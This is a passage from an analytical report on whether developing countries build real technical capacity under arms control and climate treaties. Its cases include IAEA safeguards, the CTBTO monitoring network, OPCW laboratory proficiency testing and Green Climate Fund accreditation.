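Amended protocols are easy to count but are weak evidence that a government can do the safeguards work. Haiti amended its protocol in 2020, and Saint Lucia and Maldives did so in 2021. When Mayhew and colleagues interviewed their officials in late 2022, none of the three had a working system of accounting for nuclear material. Guinea-Bissau had brought a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol into force in June 2022, also without such a system. These governments had accepted a duty they could not yet fulfil, as their officials said, which made their participation token.

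Some formal changes had no practical effect. Malaysia gave up its protocol in 2018, but the protocol had not applied since 1982, when the country received a research reactor.

Additional protocols are a slightly better sign, because they involve yearly declarations. By June 2025, 138 of the states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material also had an additional protocol in force. The agency can reach its fullest finding, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only where an additional protocol is in force. According to the EU (2026), it had done so for 75 of these states and was still evaluating the other 63. Poor record-keeping is one of several possible reasons for a state to lack the finding. Ukraine lacks it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its material.

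Late reports would be the most direct measure. Haiti struggles to report regularly because its radiation safety authority has no coordinator, support staff or budget. The agency is well placed to publish figures on late reports for every country, because 127 states were using its online portal for reports and correspondence by June 2025. The portal also logs past exchanges, so a new official can see what a predecessor sent. This is a cheap way to reduce some of the damage from staff turnover.

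Short staffing delayed Saint Lucia's amendment of its old safeguards protocol. Three people in the foreign ministry dealt with the IAEA, all alongside other jobs. The post of assistant to the country's liaison officer was vacant for a time, so nobody regarded the protocol as their responsibility, and nobody argued for filling the post. The IAEA's director general wrote in 2018, but the government acted only after the ministry gained a legal officer. The amendment then required only the attorney general's advice and the approval of the legal officer and the minister, without a vote in parliament.

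Training does not solve the problem if the trained person leaves. The lawyer who was preparing Sri Lanka's additional protocol resigned and emigrated in 2019, and the government had not found a replacement by late 2022. Attending a course can also be difficult, because officials from countries that host few embassies may have to fly to another country to apply for a visa, wait there, fly home and then travel to the course. Several officials asked for more training in their own regions, and for courses that cover safeguards, safety and export controls together, because the same person often handles all of them.

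In a foreword to the study, the safeguards lawyer Laura Rockwood writes that only a handful of the states without up-to-date agreements refuse them for political reasons. The others, she says, do not know why safeguards matter to them or lack the means. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that most breaches of treaties are not deliberate, but Benin's case complicates this view. Benin signed its safeguards agreement and both protocols in 2005 but did not bring them into force for more than a decade. In 2016 its health ministry wanted a radiotherapy centre, and the IAEA told it to establish a regulator first. After a four-day workshop in 2018, paid for by the United States, Benin brought 14 nuclear agreements into force, including those three. The lack of a regulator was a real obstacle, but the government removed it once it wanted a radiotherapy centre that required one.

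Technical cooperation can also fail as an incentive. Ethiopia updated its safeguards in 2019, but an official there regretted that the country had received no more technical cooperation as a result. Another country's head of state said "we need protection from bullets, not radiation" when asked to amend an old protocol during a conflict.

The interviews probably make the situation look better than it is. The researchers mainly approached states that had recently taken some action, and some of the states they wanted to interview had too few staff to respond.

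### Cameroon from 2004 to COMPASS

Cameroon had access to nearly every kind of safeguards help on offer. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 2004 with an old-style small quantities protocol. The government had created a radiation protection agency in 2002 but did not appoint its first managers until 2007. From 2005, IAEA staff spoke to Cameroonian delegates about an additional protocol at the IAEA's yearly conferences, and Cameroon concluded one in 2016.

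A letter from the IAEA's director general started a discussion about the old protocol. Cameroon's officials had not known how to amend it, and learned at the yearly conference that the procedure was simple. The radiation agency wrote the government a memorandum explaining the change. Officials from the foreign and justice ministries had already attended training, so there were fewer people to persuade. Cameroon amended the protocol in July 2019 and that month adopted a law covering radiation safety, nuclear security, liability and safeguards. This was 15 years after the safeguards agreement took effect and 12 years after the radiation agency began work. American officials and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that advises on treaty law, had helped.

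The law and the protocols predate COMPASS, so they are not results of it. In mid-2024, an IAEA advisory mission visited Cameroon, including a site in Douala that held a small amount of nuclear material. Its recommendations became the basis for Cameroon's workplan.

Cameroon clearly meets the first part of the test for technical capacity, because its own officials prepared the memorandum and won the government's approval. The revised protocol and the additional protocol also give inspectors the means to check its reports, which is a precondition for others to accept them. It is unclear whether this capacity would last without outside money. Cameroon's officials told the interviewers that continuous funding for such help was essential, whichever organisation provided it, and the COMPASS cycle has now ended. One way to check would be to see whether the radiation agency still sends its yearly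 declaration on time in 2030, and whether the person who prepares it learned the job from a colleague in Cameroon.

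## Monitoring stations and laboratories under the test-ban and chemical weapons treaties

Cameroon also hosts a station under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that samples the air for radioactive material from nuclear explosions. Funding for the station does not stop when a project cycle ends. In 2025 the manufacturer of the station's equipment visited to service it, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

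The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it. It cannot take effect until nine specific states also ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. A preparatory commission has already built most of the monitoring network and runs it. The commission uses the name of the body it is meant to become, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO).

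### How the network works

When finished, the test-ban treaty's monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea, and infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low-pitched for people to hear. These signals travel at known speeds, so analysts can locate an explosion by comparing when its signal reached different stations. Vibrations and sound cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles and gases such as xenon. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so the CTBTO runs mobile samplers in Japan to measure normal levels.

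The table combines the annual report's station counts with figures from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) on how much of the expected data arrived in 2024.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | Data received, 2024 | Who pays to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% | All members |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% | Host state |
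| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% | All members |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% | All members |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 95.5% (particles) | All members |

The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, where software and analysts turn them into lists of events. Every signatory can get these lists and the raw data from the whole network, whether or not it hosts a station.

### Who pays for a station in a poor country

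The common budget pays to build, run and replace the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations, except for the auxiliary seismic stations. The money comes from assessed contributions, so rich members pay most of the cost of a station in Niger. Members provided about US$3.1 billion from 1997 to 2025. They spent US$558 million of this on installing and upgrading stations, or about US$1.9 million for each of the 301 installed by mid-2025. By contrast, the hosts of the planned ozone-gas stations have not been promised funding for running costs beyond five years.

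The host state owns the station, and one of its institutions operates it, usually under a contract with the CTBTO. In Thailand, for example, the navy's Hydrographic Department operates a seismic station near Chiang Mai (Office of Atoms for Peace, 2026). Local operators keep the power on, watch the equipment and do simple repairs. CTBTO staff train them on every visit, but more difficult repairs often need outside technicians or parts from abroad.

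Getting those parts through customs can be slow. In 2025 the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. It asks each host to sign a facility agreement, which exempts CTBTO equipment from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 hosts had signed one, and 42 of these agreements were in force. An exemption costs a government very little and prevents long repair delays caused by disputes over duty.

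The CTBTO collected about 84% of the contributions due to its common budget for 2025, down from about 94% the year before, and only 104 members had paid in full by the end of the year. Members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 at US$139.3 million a year, while much of the equipment is reaching the end of its life. The CTBTO worked on replacing equipment at 62 facilities in 2025. Members gave up US$12.4 million of a US$26.1 million surplus they could have taken back, and put US$9.9 million of it into maintaining the network.

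### The stations that hosts must pay for

For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, the common budget pays only to bring them up to standard and to send their data to Vienna, while the host pays for operation, repairs and security. This resembles the ozone fund's incremental cost rule, because many of these stations already belonged to national earthquake networks and governments would presumably have run them anyway.

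That assumption does not hold where no national network maintains the station. The CTBTO has found that running costs are a serious problem for such stations in developing countries, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been paying to rescue some of them. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan started working again. The CTBTO took emergency action at others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka, and bought new equipment for Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

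Djibouti hosts an infrasound station and an auxiliary seismic station, which are funded under different rules. In 2025 the CTBTO was replacing equipment at the infrasound station as part of the regular programme, while the auxiliary seismic station depended on voluntary help. Because the two stations share a climate and a customs office, they provide about as close to a controlled comparison as treaty funding offers, although one country cannot prove much.

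The list of rescued stations shows what happens to some monitoring equipment when a poor host has to keep it running alone. The averages in the table show this less clearly. Auxiliary stations delivered 84.1% of their data, not far below the 87.8% from primary seismic stations. Hydroacoustic stations, which the common budget pays for, did no better, partly because an undersea cable at Diego Garcia needs repair. The auxiliary average also mixes stations in rich countries with the one in Bangladesh.

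### Who looks at the data

The CTBTO's member states, not the organization itself, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Most that take part have a national data centre, usually a small team in a seismological institute or a nuclear agency. Once the treaty is in force, a request to inspect a suspected test site will need 30 votes on the 51-member executive council, where African and Latin American states will hold 19 seats. A council member without its own analyst would have to rely on the assessments of other governments, some of which might be parties to the dispute.

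In 2022 the CTBTO started the National Data Centres for All programme to bring in members that were not using the network. By the end of 2025, the programme had helped 17 states to establish or re-establish a data centre and 13 to open or reopen an account for receiving data. It had also given computers and software to 19 states, with priority for the least developed, landlocked and small island states. Some of the centres had lapsed before, which suggests that new ones can lapse too. The CTBTO now plans to check on the new centres by measuring how much data they use and interviewing their staff.

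The CTBTO also ran 24 training events in 2025 for about 560 station operators, data analysts and other experts. Such training is needed partly to build confidence. The CTBTO's *Capacity building course for developing countries* quotes a participant in an earlier five-week course for eight African and Latin American countries, who said that they had "conquered the fear" of asking whether they could use the data. Djibouti and Jamaica both sent people to that course and received donated computers in 2025. The donations don't necessarily mean that the course failed, since computers wear out, but neither country can yet manage without help.

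The annual report gives only partial figures for how many members regularly use the data. Experts from 25 data centres tested new analysis software, 22 states had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and researchers in 13 countries had contracts for free access. Depending on how much they overlap, these groups cover between 25 and 60 countries, or at most about a third of the 187 members. Other data centres almost certainly use the data too. An older figure, 1,011 registered users in August 2008, doesn't show how many countries used the data, because it counts people who could log in, and one country can have dozens of them.

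### Tsunami warnings

Tsunami warning gives a government a daily reason to care about the monitoring network, even though nuclear tests have become very rare. The fastest vibrations from an undersea earthquake 1,000 kilometres from a coast arrive in about two minutes, while a tsunami crossing deep water at 700 kilometres an hour takes almost an hour and a half. A warning centre that receives the vibration data at once has most of that time to estimate the earthquake's size and clear the beaches. If the earthquake is only 100 kilometres away, the centre has about ten minutes, so each minute saved matters far more.

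National warning centres receive the data in close to real time, according to the CTBTO (2026). In 2025, Cuba and Peru signed agreements to receive it. The CTBTO also bought new equipment that year for Peru, among other countries, so Peru has gained both a use for the network and a better station to contribute to it.

Countries that use the monitoring data do not always maintain their own stations. Indonesia is among the countries most exposed to tsunamis and has long had an agreement to receive the data for tsunami warnings, yet two of its auxiliary stations were out of action until 2025. Indonesia has many earthquake sensors of its own, so it probably needed those stations less than the CTBTO did. Tsunami warning is a good reason for a country to receive the data but a weaker reason to repair any one station.

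### Paying experts to attend

The CTBTO's technical decisions go through Working Group B, a committee open to all signatories that meets in Vienna twice a year. Its meetings are hard to follow without a specialist, and many poorer members cannot afford to send one. The CTBTO began paying for some of these experts in a pilot project financed by OPEC's development fund. After the funding increased, the project supported nine experts, whom the CTBTO planned to rotate every two years. The project's successor, which the European Union helps to finance, supported one expert from each of 16 countries in 2025, including Kenya, Madagascar, Bolivia and Iran.

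In that year's second session the group approved machine-learning software that will draw up the first list of events for analysts in Vienna to check. A data centre in Madagascar benefits from having somebody who heard the argument over whether to trust that software. Rotation shares the seats among more countries, but it also removes people at about the time they have learned enough to raise objections.

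Experts from some developing countries also do skilled work for the system, which is a better sign of participation than attendance alone. Bolivia, Egypt and Mauritania nominated three of the six outside experts who evaluated a large test of the Vienna data centre in 2024. This does not show that the attendance money trained them, and of the three countries, only Bolivia was among the 16 supported in 2025.

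### How a laboratory earns designation

Laboratories' skill is measured more directly under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When inspectors bring back a sample, such as soil from the site of an alleged attack, the OPCW can send it to designated national laboratories, which have shown they can identify chemical weapons and the substances they break down into. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratory handled which sample.

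To qualify for OPCW designation, a laboratory needs accreditation for this kind of analysis under an international quality standard, usually ISO 17025. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests and scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. After designation it normally has to take a test every calendar year, and a bad result can lead to suspension or removal.

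In each test, the OPCW sends out samples containing chemicals that the laboratories must identify. They have 15 days from opening the samples to report, according to a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The report must include enough measurement data to prove each finding. The test in the spring and summer of 2025 contained seven chemicals. Finding and proving all seven earned an A, six a B, four or five a C, and three or fewer a D. Naming a chemical that was not there earned an F, however good the rest of the report was. This strictness makes sense because a false finding in a real case could lead to a state being wrongly accused of using a banned weapon.

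Even good laboratories struggle to qualify. Suppose that a laboratory never makes a false report and has a 95% chance of finding and proving each of the seven chemicals. If the results are independent, it will get an A in about 70% of tests and a B in about 26%. Its chance of getting three As, or two As and a B, in three tests is about 72%. With a 90% chance for each chemical, that falls to about 36%.

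Only 2 of the 17 regular participants, Australia and Türkiye, got an A in 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Nigeria's food and drug agency identified five chemicals and got a C, the same grade as Japan's military chemical school and Poland's army laboratory, both of which were designated. Morocco's police laboratory and a Brazilian navy laboratory also got a C. South Africa's laboratory withdrew before receiving its samples.

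### Where the laboratories are

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries in March 2026, up from 26 in 21 countries in September 2023.

| Region | Designated laboratories | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 14 | 13 |
| Asia, including Türkiye | 11 | 8 |
| North America | 2 | 1 |
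| Latin America | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 29 were under suspension. The published grades point to laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones with a C or D among their last three results. The single Latin American laboratory belongs to the Brazilian army. (The OPCW designates laboratories for blood and urine samples separately.)

Most of the 29 designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, which want to be able to identify nerve agents for their own protection. Their governments would probably maintain them without the treaty. A country with no such military programme has much less reason to buy the instruments and keep chemists practising on substances they may never encounter. The treaty does not require members to have a designated laboratory.

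### Algeria's short time on the list

In April 2024 the forensic institute of Algeria's Gendarmerie, a police force with military status, became the first African laboratory to gain designation since 2006. The OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) treats this designation, a target of the programme, as a milestone. The institute had been working with a German military research laboratory under the OPCW's twinning scheme, in which paired laboratories exchange staff for practical training. Diplomat Magazine reported that the two sides agreed in May 2023 on a 41-month project aimed at designation.

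The dates show that twinning was only part of the cause. The OPCW holds two tests a year, so at most two can have finished between the agreement and the designation. The institute needed three good results, so it must have earned at least one before the project began. According to the US Department of Justice's *Algeria*, an American programme had also mentored the institute for years and helped it gain ISO 17025 accreditation for drugs, toxicology and other police work. The accreditation did not cover chemical weapons, but the institute had learned to run a laboratory to that standard before the Germans arrived.

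In the 2025 test, Algeria's institute correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, as many as the two laboratories that got a B. But it got an F because it also reported a related chemical that the OPCW classed as a false positive. The institute was not on the March 2026 list, most likely because of the F, though the list gives no reason. The twinning project should still have been running at the time.

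Outside help contributed to one African designation, which lasted less than two years. The effort was not wasted, because the institute still has its chemists and instruments, and the police force still needs them. While designated, the institute also helped the OPCW run a course in Algiers for other African countries on taking samples in highly contaminated places. It can seek designation again, but it will need a new run of good results.

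### Training in Africa and at The Hague

The OPCW's Africa Programme began in 2008, and the organisation has extended it every three years since. The regular budget pays for its core activities, and donors add money for particular projects. In the year to May 2025 the OPCW ran 58 activities that trained or otherwise supported some 850 people from 46 African countries. The programme also covers laws, customs checks and emergency response, so the number of designated laboratories is a poor measure of its overall results. But basic legislation has also been slow, and after 17 years only 48% of the African members had passed full national laws to carry out the convention.

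Since 2016 the OPCW, with British and Czech help, has used a centre at Jinja in Uganda to train a core group of East African instructors in responding to chemical accidents and attacks. A new course teaches Africans to maintain laboratory equipment, which is useful because donated instruments often sit idle when they need repair.

The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in 2023. It houses the organisation's own laboratory and hosts courses, including one in November 2024 for chemists who support customs services. The centre can have contributed little to Algeria's designation, since the Algerian institute already had one good result when it opened. Chemists practise on modern instruments at the centre, but at home they have to use the equipment their governments have bought. The OPCW mainly provides training, advice and exchanges, so governments must still pay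 for instruments, accreditation and salaries every year.

The autumn test that ended in early 2026 drew 32 laboratories from 25 countries (OPCW, 2026), up from 27 in 22 countries a year earlier. Five of the 32 were trial participants. Chemists who want an easier start can take a competency test first.

### What a station and a test measure

A working station shows that a country has a site, a power supply and reliable operators, but it can send good data to Vienna for twenty years even if nobody in the country can read a seismogram. That lack of expertise matters a great deal to the host, though hardly at all to the other members, who get the data either way. The number of stations therefore doesn't show how many host countries can interpret the data they collect.

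A grade in a proficiency test is much harder to obtain without technical skill. A country cannot earn one by signing an agreement, sending delegates or accepting a donated machine, and the grade lapses if the country loses the skill. However, the test measures only the highest levels of skill. Nigeria's chemists proved the identity of five of seven unknown chemicals in 15 days, which shows real technical capacity by ordinary standards, but a list of designated laboratories omits this result. The grades are therefore more informative than the list. The OPCW publishes them for every country that takes part, which makes them better evidence than most treaty bodies offer.

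The two approaches can work together. The test-ban network's radionuclide laboratories, one of which is in South Africa, already take yearly proficiency tests. The CTBTO could test national data centres in a similar way by sending them recorded signals from a past event and asking where it happened, how large it was and whether it was an explosion. Some centres already practise together on invented events, so grading the answers would be a fairly small step. Publishing the grades would be a larger step, since members with weak centres might stop taking part. Even if the CTBTO showed each centre only its own grade and published the total number that passed, members would know how many of the 17 new or revived centres can do the work.

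## Climate adaptation finance

Adaptation means reducing the harm that a changing climate does, for example by planting heat-tolerant crops or building higher flood defences. It is separate from mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for its members to plan for adaptation but sets no measurable target for each country, so there is no standard test of how well a country is adapting. For poorer governments, much of the technical work is in getting the money. They must document a climate risk, design a project to address it and convince a fund that they can spend millions of dollars honestly.

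Adaptation finance involves far larger sums than any of the other regimes. Rich countries provided US$25.9 billion in public adaptation finance to developing countries in 2023, about six times what the Multilateral Fund had approved in its whole history. According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025), UNEP estimated that developing countries will need US$310–365 billion a year by 2035. The lower figure comes from models of adaptation costs, and the higher one from the needs governments listed in their own plans.

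### Why the extra cost has no clear answer

Suppose a coastal town floods every few years because it could never afford a drain. A drain designed for the rainfall of the past fifty years would cost US$10 million, and one large enough for the heavier rain expected by 2060 would cost US$12 million. Under the ozone fund's incremental cost rule, the grant would be US$2 million, on the assumption that the town would have built the smaller drain anyway. But without the grant the town would have built nothing, so the whole US$12 million is extra. A strict donor could also argue for less than US$2 million, since climate models disagree about how much more rain will fall.

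In the ozone example, the owner of the refrigerator factory had a replacement budget, so the fund could check its baseline. For the drain, the fund has to guess what a poor government would have done. If it assumes that every town would have built the smaller drain, a town with US$10 million can add the fund's US$2 million and build the larger one, but a town with no money cannot use the US$2 million.

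The older reasoning behind incremental cost is even less useful for adaptation. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays from its main fund for the extra cost of producing global benefits, such as lower emissions. A drain benefits the people who live beside it, so on that logic a town would get nothing for building one.

The climate funds have each found a way around the problem of setting baselines. The Least Developed Countries Fund, which the GEF manages, offered an optional sliding scale that covered up to the full cost of the smallest projects and about a quarter of the cost of the largest. Applicants who used it did not have to argue about baselines. The Adaptation Fund pays the full cost of a project's adaptation activities and does not require co-financing. The Green Climate Fund (GCF) can pay full or incremental costs, as agreed with the applicant, but it has asked applicants to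 show that climate change, and not just poverty or ordinary bad weather, is causing the problem they want to address.

That requirement is hard to meet in a country with few rain gauges and short records. It also brings the dispute about development into the board's decisions. In April 2017 the Green Climate Fund's board declined to approve a drought project of about US$100 million in Ethiopia, partly because some members regarded it as ordinary development. Six months later it approved a smaller version, with US$45 million from the fund. In 2022 the board relaxed its position and accepted the best available information, including local and indigenous knowledge, as evidence.

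### Who holds the money

The UN climate funds get most of the attention in negotiations but provide only a small part of adaptation finance. Development banks such as the World Bank supplied 57% of it in 2023. The four UN funds that support adaptation approved about US$920 million for new projects in 2024. This was 86% more than their average over the previous five years, according to the research institute IISD, but only about 3% of all adaptation finance that year.

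| Channel | Who decides | Source of money | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid from single governments | The donor | Its aid budget | 40% |
| Development banks | Boards on which votes largely follow shareholdings | Members' capital and borrowing | 57% |
| Least Developed Countries Fund | GEF council of 32; a formal vote needs 60% of members and 60% of contributions | Voluntary contributions | 3% for all the UN funds |
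| Adaptation Fund | Board with a developing-country majority; two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Share of carbon credits, voluntary contributions | as above |
| Green Climate Fund | 24 members, half from developing countries; four-fifths vote if consensus fails | Voluntary pledges every four years | as above |

The type of money differs as much as the voting rules. Loans and other debt made up 58% of adaptation finance in 2022–2023, and in 2023 loans at or near market rates exceeded concessional loans for the first time. A loan can make sense for a port, which earns fees to repay it, but it is a poor way to pay for a drain or a weather service, which earn nothing, and a worse way to pay the salaries of the people who plan them.

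Recipients have more control over the Adaptation Fund than over any other channel, and the fund is short of money. This fits the expectation that donors give less where they can be outvoted. The GCF, where donors hold half the seats, received pledges of US$10.64 billion for 2024–2027. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the GCF also pays for mitigation, and the Least Developed Countries Fund is also small even though its largest donors can block decisions.

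Equal board seats did not protect the GCF's funding from a change of government in the United States. Climate Funds Update (2026) records that the second Trump administration cancelled a US$3 billion pledge for the current funding period and US$1 billion still unpaid from the first. The United States also gave up its board seat in January 2026. All three UN funds in the table depend on money that donors can withhold, so a national institution that has spent two years qualifying for a grant risks not receiving it.

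### How much of it is adaptation

Donor governments decide for themselves which projects count as adaptation. They report their aid to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and mark whether adaptation is each project's principal aim, a significant aim or not an aim. When adaptation is only a significant aim, some donors count the project's full value and others count 40% or less. A US$50 million irrigation scheme can therefore add US$50 million to one country's total and US$20 million to another's. The development banks use a stricter method, under which they are supposed to identify the climate risk, state the intention to reduce it and count only the parts of the project that do so.

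Several outside reviews have checked whether donors label adaptation aid correctly. Romain Weikmans and colleagues reviewed the 5,201 projects that donors had reported for 2012 and found many with no clear adaptation aim (*Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, 2017). The aid organisation CARE examined 112 projects in six countries for *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021) and judged that donors had overstated their adaptation finance by US$2.6 billion, or 42% of the US$6.2 billion reported. In *Unaccountable Accounting* (2022), Oxfam found that it could not confirm up to 40% of the climate finance the World Bank claimed for 2020, which included mitigation, from the bank's published information.

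If the 42% overstatement that CARE found applied everywhere, the real total for 2023 would be about US$15 billion instead of US$26 billion. The figure probably does not apply exactly, because six countries are a small sample and campaign groups have an interest in finding exaggeration. Reviewers working from project documents can also honestly disagree about how much of a road with larger culverts counts as adaptation. But if honest disagreement were the only source of error, reviews would find understatement about as often as overstatement, and they have mostly found overstatement.

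### From application to grant

The Adaptation Fund was the first climate fund to offer accredited national institutions direct access, and the Green Climate Fund later did the same. The Least Developed Countries Fund distributes money only through agencies that the Global Environment Facility has approved.

Accreditation to the Green Climate Fund (GCF) begins when a government-designated office nominates an institution, often a ministry, an environment agency or a development bank. The institution submits its audited accounts, its rules for buying goods and investigating fraud, its environmental and gender policies, and examples of projects it has managed. The fund's staff check that the application is complete, and a panel of outside experts reviews it. The board then decides whether to accredit the institution, and limits the size and environmental risk of the projects it may take on. The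 institution and the fund then sign a legal agreement, and the accreditation normally runs for five years.

The institution still has to write a funding proposal, with a feasibility study, a budget, evidence of the climate risk and a letter from the government saying that it has no objection. Fund staff and a separate technical panel review the proposal before the board votes on it. If the board approves it, the institution must sign another contract and meet a set of conditions before it receives the first payment.

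Getting money from the Green Climate Fund (GCF) takes a long time. Mafalda Duarte, who became its executive director in 2023, set out to cut the review of a proposal from about 24 months to nine. In July 2025 the board also approved a nine-month standard for new accreditation applications, according to DevelopmentAid's *Green Climate Fund hits $1.2B record for climate projects*. The legal backlog has shrunk, but payments still lag far behind approvals. In the coming years the fund aims to approve US$2.7–3 billion a year and pay out about US$1.1–1.2 billion, roughly 40% as much.

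### Senegal's coastal project

In March 2010, the Adaptation Fund's board accredited Senegal's Centre de Suivi Ecologique, the first national institution to complete the process. The centre, in Dakar, grew out of a 1980s project that used satellite images to monitor pasture after the Sahel droughts. By the time it applied, it had scientists on its staff, long experience of managing foreign donors' money and accounts separate from those of a ministry.

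The centre proposed to protect three places on the coast south of Dakar. At Rufisque the sea was eroding a residential district, at Saly it was washing away the beach that hotels and fishing crews depended on, and at Joal salt water was spoiling rice fields. The board approved US$8.6 million later in 2010, and work started in January 2011. The centre supervised the project and managed the money, while the government's environment department, an environmental organisation called Green Senegal and a women's association in Joal carried out the work. The works included a sea wall at Rufisque and a dyke at Joal to keep out salt water, and the project was completed by the middle of the decade.

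The fund limits an institution's management fee to 8.5% of a project's budget, so the centre can have earned at most about US$0.7 million, which is several years' pay for a small team. In 2015 the centre was also among the first institutions the GCF accredited, and that November it won one of the GCF's first eight grants, US$7.6 million to restore farmland damaged by salt. It has since advised institutions in other African countries on their own applications.

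The centre does well on the test for technical capacity. Its own staff ran the projects, two funds accepted its standards, and it kept its ability to win and manage grants after the first one ended. But it already had much of this ability in 2010. Accreditation gave a competent institution a larger role, much as the OPCW's designation recognised an Algerian laboratory that American trainers had helped for years. It is less clear who will maintain the sea wall. Project grants pay for construction, and a municipality or ministry is then responsible for repairs.

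### Accredited bodies without projects

Few countries have had Senegal's success. *The promise of direct access to climate finance* (Treichel, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London, examined both funds and focused on the least developed countries and small island states. In January 2026, 60 of the 76 eligible countries in these groups had no project that was financed by either fund and run by a national institution.

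| | Green Climate Fund | Adaptation Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Committed in total | almost US$20 billion | about US$1.5 billion |
| Share through national institutions | 9.5% | 21–23% |
| National institutions accredited for at least 22 months that have no project | 38 of 67 | 2 |

Treichel and colleagues left out institutions accredited for less than 22 months because a proposal could hardly have passed through the GCF's process in that time. This makes the 38 more damning, since the institutions they included had met the fund's standards and had time to use their status, yet more than half had not got a proposal through.

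In a 2022 brief, the Independent Evaluation Unit of the Green Climate Fund (GCF), which reports to the board rather than to management, found that 66% of accredited direct access bodies had no funding proposal and 20% had not even submitted a concept note. It put the share of funding approved through these bodies at 23%, up from 12% in the fund's first years. The share is now just under 26%, most of it through regional bodies. International agencies and banks manage the rest.

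The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit (2023) makes a convincing case in its review of direct access that the fund had assumed any institution able to get accredited could also design projects, get them approved and carry them out. Accreditation examines policies and past accounts but does not require a proposal, so it does not test whether an institution can design a project. The review also found that the fund handled national and international applicants in almost the same way, so an environment agency with two people working on climate finance faces much the same forms as the World Bank.

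Economies of scale make the competition more unequal. In 2025 the GCF's board approved 50 proposals worth US$3.25 billion, an average of US$65 million each. If preparing a proposal costs US$500,000 whatever its size, that is under 1% of a US$65 million project but 5% of a US$10 million one, which the GCF classes as "micro". An international agency with twenty projects can keep a permanent team that knows what reviewers want, and spread the cost of a failed proposal over the others. A national institution with one project has to learn the process from scratch, and may lose the staff who learned it before it applies again. Treichel and colleagues call the result an "economy of bureaucratic learning", in which the few countries that know the procedures keep winning.

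The Adaptation Fund's better record supports this reading. It caps standard single-country projects at US$10 million and each country's total funding at US$40 million. A national institution there mostly claims its own country's allowance, whereas at the GCF it competes with much larger applicants for the same money. However, Adaptation Fund awards are also concentrated among repeat winners, and international and regional bodies still receive over three-quarters of the fund's money.

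The preface to the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *IEU Synthesis on Access in the GCF* (2024) begins, "Access has become somewhat inscrutable". Climate Funds Update called the 2025 accreditation reform radical, but said it remained to be seen whether it would bring in more proposals from national and regional bodies. The reform speeds up accreditation, which 67 national institutions had already completed, so it will help most where a government has no accredited body. In 2022 only 37% of eligible countries had an accredited body.

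### What readiness grants buy

Both funds give small grants to prepare countries for large ones. The GCF's readiness programme originally offered each country up to US$1 million a year, plus a one-time allowance of up to US$3 million for writing a national adaptation plan. The money can pay for training the designated office, drawing up a list of projects or bringing an institution's rules up to the standard for accreditation. An international agency or consulting firm often manages the grant for the government. The Adaptation Fund's programme is smaller and includes grants for experienced institutions, such as Senegal's centre, to coach newer ones.

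The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit (2023) regards readiness as the GCF's key programme for meeting developing countries' needs. Treichel and colleagues, who interviewed officials from recipient countries and from the funds, found that governments valued the grants, but described them as often transactional. A grant typically produces a policy, a plan or an accredited institution, which the fund can count, but leaves the country little better able to run a project. Buntaine and colleagues found that World Bank lending also set easy targets that concerned the form of institutions.

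Ozone offices have steady funding and learn by handling real import licences and annual reports. A readiness grant may be much larger in a given year, but it pays for preparation, which stops when the grant ends. The GCF in effect expects governments to keep their trained staff until the first project arrives, without funding them in the meantime. If that takes four years, those staff may have left.

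Treichel and colleagues want to reverse the order, an approach they call "readiness in practice", so that institutions learn by running projects and get technical help as problems come up. The usual objection is that a fund giving millions to untested institutions will sometimes lose the money, and that one public scandal could hurt it far more by reducing donors' goodwill. Small first grants with close supervision would limit that risk. Senegal's US$8.6 million was a small first grant by the GCF's standards, and others could be a tenth of that size. Supervising small projects is expensive per dollar, though, and someone has to accept that expense if institutions are to learn this way.

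### Institutions that kept going

Defenders of direct access can cite Ethiopia and Antigua and Barbuda as well as Senegal. The reduced Ethiopian drought project went to the country's finance ministry, which the GCF had accredited, rather than to an international agency. In Antigua and Barbuda, which has around 100,000 people, the government's environment department won about US$10 million from the Adaptation Fund for flood protection in one watershed. It then won US$20 million from the GCF in 2018 for a project that also covers Dominica and Grenada, and a further grant in 2020 to make buildings withstand hurricanes.

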